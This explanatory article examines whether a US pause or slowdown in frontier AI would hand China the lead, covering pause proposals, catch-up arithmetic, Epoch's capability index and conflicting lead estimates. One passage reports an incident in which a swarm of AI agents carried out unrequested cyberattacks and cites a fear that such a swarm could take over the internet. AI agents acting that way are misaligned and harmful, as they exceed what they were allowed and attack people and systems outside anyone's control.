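# How long a lead over China a Western pause in frontier AI would give up

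## The claim that a pause would hand the lead to China

Developers in the United States make the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, followed by developers in China. Since 2023, researchers, executives and laboratory employees have proposed that the leading developers stop or slow down for a time so that work on safety can catch up with what the models can do. Opponents answer that China would keep going and overtake the American laboratories during the pause. That answer depends partly on a political judgment about China, and partly on how long a lead the United States has when a pause begins and how long Chinese developers would need to close it.

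### The companies and the vocabulary

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date. Few companies work at or near it. The American ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (including its subsidiary Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), and Moonshot AI (Kimi). A Western pause would therefore be an American one in nearly every respect. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Mistral, the Paris firm that is Europe's main entrant, has not reached the frontier. America's partners matter chiefly as suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan uses machines from ASML in the Netherlands to manufacture the chips that the American firm Nvidia designs.

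Advanced AI chips provide compute, the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and said democracies had a substantial lead in it. US and allied export controls help preserve that lead by limiting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese laboratories have still stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this partly to their smuggling chips and using American compute through data centers in other countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

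In this debate, a lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually stated in months. Evaluators compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through servers the developer controls. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, claimed in a July letter to the Secretary of Commerce that America leads in the "most cutting edge, closed models" and worried that American companies were coming to rely on Chinese models. How the Chinese models became so good is also disputed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that Chinese firms train their models on the outputs of stronger, closed American ones, a practice called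 distillation (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). Two months earlier, he had threatened sanctions if the government found that Chinese developers had stolen American intellectual property (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026).

A pause halts the development of more capable frontier models for a stated time. Pacing is milder because developers only slow their work deliberately, without stopping. A pause also differs from a ban on existing models, because it applies to models that haven't been developed yet. The White House imposed such a ban in June 2026, when it used export-control law to keep Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for a couple of weeks (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The government feared that users could get around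 the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statements

The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when a group of technology executives and academics signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of advanced AI systems. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, Elon Musk among the first, but the laboratories did not stop. *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks* (Prakash, 2023) records two early objections about China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China", and wanted an urgent discussion of guardrails instead. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested early in OpenAI, attributed the advantage to China's ability to "take many more risks, make many more errors". He also suspected that Musk wanted the pause so that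 he could catch up. In Prakash's account, neither man estimated how long the American lead was.

Three years later, on July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The version that lists signatures has 1,171, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher count the next day. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

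The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which they believed the world still lacked. They did not ask for a pause. Their statement already conceded much of the objection, saying that every company and every country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in a comment beside the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

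Amodei had earlier held that stopping, or even slowing much, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on whatever the democracies did. In September, however, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the construction of the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought researchers could make good use of extra time in 2026, but that the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach them much about the dangers.

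Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers give outside evaluators standing access to their work, much as bank supervisors sit inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that the United States would keep its lead if the pacing were coordinated. In November he added proposals for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call to slow down. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that their companies and Amodei's build most of the frontier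 models with which the United States is competing against China.

President Donald Trump refused within days. "We're leading China in AI", he told reporters in Ireland, and he wanted to keep it that way. Garekar quotes him as adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, the administration flatly rejected the industry's calls to pace or slow down, citing the race with China. Bessent, who leads the government's AI talks with China, had already said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

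Bessent was more relaxed about restraint by individual companies. In an October interview on *The Axios Show*, he said that he wanted "safe acceleration", but when he heard that some executives feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had told Amodei much the same, that a worried company needs nobody's permission to slow down. This is consistent with objecting to a pause that binds all American companies, because when only one slows down, its American rivals carry on and the national lead may hardly change.

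### The objection, premise by premise

The objection is that a pause would stop American progress while China continued at the same speed, so a pause longer than the American lead would end with China ahead.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and some simple arithmetic shows what they leave open. Let $D$ be the distance between the best American and the best Chinese model when the pause begins, in points on some scale of capability. Let $c$ be the number of points that Chinese developers gain per month during the pause, and $u$ the number that American developers still gain in spite of it. If both speeds are steady and $c$ is larger than $u$, China draws level after

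$$T = \frac{D}{c-u}$$

months. A pause of $P$ months ends with China in front only if $P$ is greater than $T$. In its usual form the objection sets $u$ to zero and $c$ to whatever China's speed was before.

Modest changes to those two settings can greatly change how long China takes to catch up. If the US leads by 12 points and China gains 2 points a month, numbers chosen for easy division and not as estimates, China catches up in 6 months if American progress stops completely. If the US still gains half a point a month, China takes 8 months. If Chinese progress also slows to 1.5 points a month, it takes 12, twice as long as in the first case. But if China gains 3 points a month and the US gains none, it takes only 4.

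The distance $D$ is hard to pin down because there are several leads. The public frontier is the best model that outsiders can use, while the internal frontier is the best model that exists inside a laboratory. The gap between the countries may not be the same for both. A lead in compute or chip production capacity affects how fast each side can move, but does not directly show how far apart their models are. Politicians tend to conflate these leads or describe them in units that can't be compared with the length of a pause. In the interview that Brown reported, Bessent called Chinese models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones. Even if that is right, comparing it with a six-month pause requires knowing how long the last 10 or 20 percent takes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but still asks which capabilities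 the lead concerns, how large it is and how long it would last.

The quantity $u$, how much American progress would stop, depends on the terms of the pause. A rule against training larger models might leave companies free to run small experiments, find more efficient training methods, improve the models they have, or install more chips. Each of these could advance the American frontier during the pause or soon afterward. $u$ also depends on how many laboratories pause, because, as Bessent's and Sacks's remarks illustrate, a halt at one or three laboratories would leave others in the country free to continue.

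The objection's value for China's speed, $c$, comes from the recent past, when Chinese developers were following an advancing American frontier. If Bessent is right that they distill from American models, part of their speed comes from American progress, and a pause would eventually leave them without a better model to learn from. That would matter most when they had nearly caught up, since matching an existing model is a different task from building the first one that surpasses it. Chinese developers could also speed up if they obtained more chips, or if Khosla was right that they are freer to take risks. The number of chips they can make or buy is a separate quantity to consider, because it limits how far $c$ could rise.

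The Chinese government could also change $c$ by policy, but in September 2026 it showed no wish to. The Foreign Ministry pushed back against the American companies' calls to slow down and warned of "fear-mongering", Curi and Caputo reported. The two governments have been discussing narrower measures. Before a summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent described a dialogue in which they would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that competition would continue. In the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz urged the two governments to discuss pacing itself. Until they do, it is reasonable to assume that China would not join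 a pause, though this assumption is still weaker than assuming that its speed would stay the same.

The designers of a pause can choose only one of these quantities, its length $P$, and the proposals differ widely on it. The 2023 signatories proposed six months, while those of July 2026 didn't specify a length. Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but through slower progress rather than a halt, so $u$ would stay well above zero in the formula.

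Schmidt's 2023 remark is true of almost any pause that China does not join, because even a pause of a few weeks narrows the gap a little. The claim that a pause would hand China the lead is stronger, and it holds only if $P$ exceeds $T$. Even then, China's lead at the end of the pause would be only the progress its developers had made since catching up, and the American companies would resume with whatever chips they had kept or added in the meantime. How long China stayed ahead would depend on how fast each side could progress after that.

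## Two ways to state a lead in months

When someone reports that China is six months behind, they nearly always mean the time since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. This is usually called the backward-looking gap. The figure that matters for a pause is the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American frontier. Past release dates can't determine this gap, because it depends on how fast Chinese developers will progress.

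### The two formulas

Write $A(t)$ for the capability of the best American model at date $t$ and $C(t)$ for that of the best Chinese model, both on the same scale. At a date $t_0$, the backward-looking gap is the length of time $B$ for which

$$A(t_0-B)=C(t_0),$$

and the forward-looking gap is the length of time $F$ for which

$$C(t_0+F)=A(t_0).$$

With steady speeds, both reduce to a division. Let $D$ again be the distance between the two frontiers in points. Let $c$ be China's speed and let $u$ now stand for the American speed before any pause, both in points per year. Then, in years,

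$$B=\frac{D}{u}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F=\frac{D}{c}.$$

The two gaps are equal only if China advances as fast as the United States has. Suppose the United States leads by 7 points and has been gaining 14 a year. The backward-looking gap is then six months. China would need twelve months to gain those 7 points at 7 points a year, and three months at 28.

A pause holds the American level at $A(t_0)$, so the earlier rate of American progress no longer matters. China catches up after a time $D/c$, which is the catch-up time $T$ of the previous section with American progress set to zero. Even if China progresses more slowly than the United States and would never catch up while both continued, it would catch up during a long enough pause. A forecast that China will not close the gap while both continue is therefore no evidence that a pause is safe.

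Dividing one formula by the other gives $F = B \times u/c$, so anyone who knows the ratio of the speeds can convert a published lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That seven-month backward-looking lead becomes a forward-looking lead of more than nine months if China moves at three quarters of the American speed, or three and a half months if it moves at twice the American speed. Anyone who compares the seven months directly with the length of a pause is assuming that the speeds are equal.

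### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Both formulas need a scale on which differences in points are meaningful. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because models typically get close to full marks within one to three years. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different exams.

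Each model has one number in this scheme, its latent capability $\theta$. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty $d$ and a slope $s$. The score that the index predicts for a model on a benchmark is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\theta-d)}}.$$

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, while models at 155, 160 and 170 score 73%, 88% and 98%, respectively. Above 170, scores barely differ between models, so comparing them requires a harder benchmark.

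*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026) gives a real example from Anthropic's own version of the index. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, has a difficulty of slightly under 130 on that index. Claude 3 Opus has a capability just below that, so it should score a little under 50%, and it actually scored 50.4%.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Because many models share benchmarks, a model doesn't need results on all of them, but Epoch requires at least four before it gives a general score. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly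 to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

A lead measured with the index can change later, because Epoch fits everything jointly and new results can shift the score of an old model whose own results haven't changed. Developers can also train toward the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the gap between the mostly closed American frontier and the mostly open Chinese one is larger than the index shows.

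The index also gives a value for $u$. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, 13 models, all American, have set a new record since the first reasoning models of September 2024. A straight line through their scores rises by 14 points a year.

### The lead when Kimi K3 appeared

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. By Moonshot's own figures, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those American models had been out for seven weeks, so these results alone would suggest that the American lead had nearly vanished. However, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity or biology. On FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

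*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* first estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch's scale within days of the model's announcement. It converted the model's score on another index and got 158.3 (80% interval 154.5 to 162.0). Epoch's first test results then allowed a direct calculation, which gave 155.53 (90% interval 153.87 to 158.21). The 2.8-point difference between the estimates is equivalent to more than two months of American progress.

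To measure the backward-looking gap, the analysis placed Kimi K3's score between those of two American record-holders. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K3, on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored higher, on March 5. The American frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level between those dates, 5.29 to 4.37 months before Kimi K3 appeared. Interpolating between the two scores gives 5.27 months, because Kimi K3 was almost level with GPT-5.3 Codex. A second method fitted one trend line to the American frontier and another to the Chinese, and found that the lines were 6.08 months apart in time.

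The target for the forward-looking gap is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026 (its staff had used it since February). Epoch had no score for it, so the analysis uses a score of 161, converted from Anthropic's own figure, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, 11 months after the launch. The 90% band around that line puts the match between December 28, 2026 (8.72 months after the launch) and June 18, 2027 (14.38 months).

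Those 11 months run from April. For a pause that began on the day Kimi K3 came out, the same forecast leaves only 7.7.

| How the lead was measured | Months |
|---|---|
| From the nearest better American model to Kimi K3 | 4.4 |
| From the nearest weaker American model to Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| Between the American and Chinese trend lines | 6.1 |
| From Mythos Preview's launch to the forecast Chinese match | 11.0 (8.7 to 14.4) |
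| From Kimi K3's release to the same forecast match | 7.7 (5.4 to 11.1) |

The analysis also found no date at which the Chinese trend would cross the American one if both countries keep advancing. The March 2027 date applies if the Americans stop.

### Why neighboring models and fitted lines disagree

Frontier capability rises in steps, because laboratories release new models every few weeks or months. Counting the lag from models with neighboring scores accounts for those steps, but the result depends heavily on when companies released their models and on the exact score of one new model. By September, Epoch had revised Kimi K3's score to 157.33, with a 90% interval from 154.74 to 159.70. The central value still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the bracket is unchanged. But at the bottom of the interval, the nearest better American model is GPT-5.2 Pro, from the previous December,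 and the lag is seven months. At the top, it is GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, and the lag is under three months.

Fitting lines averages out that noise but partly discounts the newest model. In Epoch's September scores, twelve Chinese models set a national record between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3. A straight line through their scores rises by 10.7 points a year and reaches 154.2 on the day of Kimi K3's release, about 3 points below Kimi K3's actual score. Measuring the gap between fitted lines uses that lower value for China, so the gap comes out longer.

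The July analysis used the lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It noted that they hide breaks in a trend and "could disadvantage Kimi-K3", but found no strong reason to expect a break. The two earlier changes of pace it identified came from reasoning models and agents, whereas Kimi K3 stood out for its size.

Epoch's revised score for Claude Fable 5, the best public American model at the time, was 162.5, about 5.2 points above Kimi K3's. Dividing that lead by the American speed ($u$ = 14) gives a backward-looking gap of 4.4 months, and dividing it by the Chinese speed ($c$ = 10.7) gives a forward-looking gap of 5.8 months.

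Steady speeds are sometimes a poor approximation. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months and 8 points behind the closed frontier. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take nearly seven months. Part of the difference may arise because the frontier advances in steps, so a lag counted back to the first better model can be short even when that model was much better. A frontier that has been rising faster than its long-run trend would have the same effect. The blog post *On Kimi K3*, which put the model at least four months behind with a median guess of six, describes this faster rise with the phrase "the months are denser now." During a pause, China has to close the gap in points, which can stay the same even when the lead in months shrinks.

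### How the forecast turned out

On October 23, 2026, 14 weeks after Kimi K3, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Its reported ECI is 162. Taken at face value, that score means China matched Mythos Preview about six and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch. The forecast was 11 months, with a 90% band starting at 8.7 months. The July analysis had also extrapolated Moonshot's record separately from that of the other Chinese laboratories. This gave an earlier match date of December 23, with a range starting on November 7, but K3.1 Pro arrived before that range began.

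The figure of 162 needs some care because it comes from a reader of Epoch's live chart; Epoch's data of September 1 predates the model. In November, on the forum LessWrong, the user StanislavKrym quoted the figure under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), to the nearest point and without an error range. He or she added that GPT-5.5 Pro had been the first model to exceed that level, on April 23. This fits the September data, in which GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 has 162.5. The upper end of the scale had evidently moved little between September and November.

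The scale had moved between July and September, however. The July analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 160 and estimated Mythos Preview at one point more. By September, Fable 5's score was 162.5. If Mythos Preview is still a point ahead, it would score about 163.5 on the newer scale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.5 points below it. Changes to the statistical method can also shift scores. Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) says, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

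The error ranges are wider than that shortfall. Epoch's 90% intervals for models scoring near 162 extend roughly 3 points either way, and the estimate for Mythos Preview was uncertain by 3 points downward and 5 upward. It is therefore unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos Preview.

It is much more certain that China ran ahead of the forecast, because that comparison doesn't depend on Mythos Preview. The line through the twelve Chinese record-holders, extended to October 23, is at 157.1, and it doesn't reach 162 until April 2027. Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro's true score were 159, at the bottom of a plausible range, the model would still have come two months before the line reached that score.

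Most of the forecast's error came from its starting point. The line through Epoch's September scores crosses 161 in early March 2027, almost the same date as in the July analysis. If the line instead starts at Kimi K3's own revised score and keeps the same slope of 10.7 points a year, it crosses 161 in mid-November. Kimi K3 had looked like a possible outlier, but the next model's score showed that it wasn't.

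The rest comes from the speed of recent Chinese progress. From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese record rose by 4.7 points in 99 days, a pace of about 17 points a year. One reason the rise was so fast is that Moonshot didn't train a new model from scratch. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's behavior and skills. Moonshot put substantially more computing power into reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. A laboratory that has just built a large base model may be able to make several such improvements to it, and a trend fitted to earlier releases doesn't account for them.

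A forecast based only on the most recent months would have been more accurate, but mostly by luck. The Chinese record rose at nearly 20 points a year between January and July 2026, and extending that pace from Kimi K3 gives 162 by mid-October. The same method applied in January to the preceding six months gives about 7 points a year, which would have predicted a score near 151 for July, 6 points below Kimi K3's actual score. Estimates of $c$ therefore range from 7 to 20 points a year depending on the window, and the forward-looking gap is inversely proportional to $c$.

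The published range was a confidence band around the Chinese trend line, with Mythos Preview's score held fixed. It measured uncertainty about the line itself, so it didn't cover this kind of error. Individual models scatter around any trend line, and the first to reach a given level will often be one that scores above the line. Epoch's projection of the American frontier allows for this scatter. For October 22, 2026, its trend line is at 167.2, and its 90% interval for the next record-holder runs from 163.7 to 173.1. A forecast of when China will match a particular model needs a similar interval, and it still has to assume that the trend won't break.

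The backward-looking gap grew even though the forward-looking forecast proved too long. Counted from the nearest better American model, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind in October. Chinese developers had sped up, but American developers had crossed the same stretch of the scale exceptionally fast. Between GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, the American record rose by 5.5 points in 11 weeks, almost twice the usual pace. Someone who looked only at the backward-looking gap would have concluded in October that the United States had more time to spare than in July.

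Errors of this size can determine whether a pause gives up the whole lead. Suppose the American labs had paused for six months from the day Kimi K3 appeared, with Mythos Preview as their best model. On the July forecast, they would have resumed in mid-January, seven weeks before China caught up. If Chinese models had still improved as they actually did, China would have matched Mythos Preview, or come within a point or two of it, by late October, almost three months before the pause ended.

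The outcome might have been different if the Americans had actually stopped. In December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models. Every value of $c$ in these calculations combines the two.

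## Why published estimates of the lead disagree

Every lag calculated so far uses one scale, Epoch's index. Evaluators who applied other measures to the same models, sometimes in the same weeks, have reported leads ranging from almost nothing to eight months. In April 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the conclusion of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Soon afterward, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported a US government agency's conclusion.

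Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from late April, trailed the American frontier ranged from about two months to eight, depending on the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Department of Commerce, placed it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own technical report had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated a lag of 2.2 months.

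Stanford's figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one, so it isn't in months. In March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464.

Three other estimates measure something slightly different. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, covers only cyber capabilities. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) takes its figure from the Progress Index, which measures how long one model takes to reach another's level.

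| Date | Chinese model | Yardstick | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best at each date | Capabilities index, Epoch AI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model of any country | Capabilities index, Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| March 2026 | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview | Arena votes, Stanford AI Index | 39 rating points, or 2.7% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields, CAISI | About 8 months |
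| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection of tests | About 2 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | 2.2 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Capabilities index, same analysis | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyberattack tests, UK AISI and CAISI | Large, but not stated in months |
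| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, EconoTimes | 93 days |

People who follow the field closely have mostly guessed that the lead is around half a year. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it was "only maybe three to six months", as quoted in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put it at six months in January 2026, according to PolitiFact, which also notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called China "nanoseconds" behind. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months in its 2026 report *Red Lines*, according to a Chinese translation republished by the site Huxiu (2026). In October Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said about six months, and in November the China analyst Dan Wang said six to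 nine. These estimates draw on much the same benchmarks as the table, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Tests near their ceiling

CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro largely explain why estimates of how far the model is behind range from two to eight months. GPT-5.5 came out within days of V4 Pro, and Opus 4.6 is one of the models DeepSeek considered equal to V4 Pro.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
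|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, non-public set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

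On the mathematics contests, V4 Pro is at most 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6. On the last three tests, it trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. Someone who reported only the upper rows could honestly say that China had caught up.

A score can't exceed 100%, so strong models get similar scores on an easy test however much their capabilities differ. On the hypothetical benchmark from the previous section, models with capabilities of 145 and 155 score 27% and 73%, a gap of 46 percentage points. Models at 170 and 180 score 98.2% and 99.8%, a gap of only 1.6 points. In both pairs, the stronger model is 10 index points ahead, which is about eight and a half months of progress at the American frontier's usual speed.

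CAISI corrects for this with item response theory, as Epoch does, but uses a simpler version that estimates a difficulty for each question and not a separate slope. Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and V4 Pro scores 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

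This problem affects comparisons over several years the most. The Next Web compares the Arena figure with the gap in May 2023, when American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks. Some of the narrowing since then is real, but scores on those benchmarks would have converged somewhat anyway as both countries' models approached full marks. SemiAnalysis avoids this by judging open and closed models on the tests that mattered in each period. Its tests for 2023 are multiple-choice questions, word problems and single-function programs. They separated the models of that time, with GPT-3.5 Turbo getting a combined score of 75.7 and Meta's open Llama 2 getting 39.9, but they are too easy to separate the leading models of 2026.

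### Votes, and what a small percentage hides

Arena has no ceiling, but it measures which answer people like better. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 39 points therefore means odds of $10^{39/400}$, or about 1.25 to one, so voters would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That preference is slight, but many prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, and then tone and layout can decide the vote. The ability to carry out a long piece of research doesn't help a model when the user wants an email rewritten.

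The 2.7% is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on the arbitrary zero point of Arena's ratings. It is a 39-point lead divided by a rating of 1,464. With the same votes, the lead would have been 1.6% if Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher, and 8.4% if it had started 1,000 points lower. The Next Web treats this ratio as a difference in test scores when it describes the American lead as less than three percentage points.

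Epoch's index also has an arbitrary zero, and a small percentage difference on it can represent many months of progress. The American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and stood at about 162 in mid-2026, so a year of progress is less than 9% of the score. A 2.7% lead would be 4.4 points, or nearly four months. GPT-5.5 scores only 5.5% higher than GPT-5, yet OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Bessent's upper figure of 90% surely didn't refer to this scale, but if it did, it would mean a lead of 14 months.

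News reports nevertheless keep giving the gap as a percentage. On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure for March was lower.

### Who chooses the tests

Developers choose which results to publish when they launch a model, and they have an incentive to choose flattering ones. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's poor results on other tests. Most of the shortfall appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

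Two of those tests, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, aren't public, so developers can't easily train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. On the two software tests, V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 16 behind on PortBench. The gap would be wider on PortBench if DeepSeek had trained toward the public test. But PortBench is also harder, which would widen the gap anyway, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the difference comes from training.

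CAISI's estimate of eight months is open to several objections. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, but it used only one test each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Those two tests and PortBench, which makes up half of the software engineering field, carry half the total weight, and they are the three on which V4 Pro did worst. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's result on the cybersecurity test from a subset of the challenges. It hadn't yet published a detailed description of PortBench, so outsiders couldn't judge whether that test was fair. CAISI is also part of the US government and so isn't a neutral party, though it published its scores and most of its method.

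V4 Pro may not have been the best Chinese model that week, either. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), it scored 52, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 1.6 points higher than GPT-5, and the first American model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. That puts the lag at five months, while CAISI reported eight for the same month. The three-month difference may come partly from the choice of Chinese model and partly from the choice of tests.

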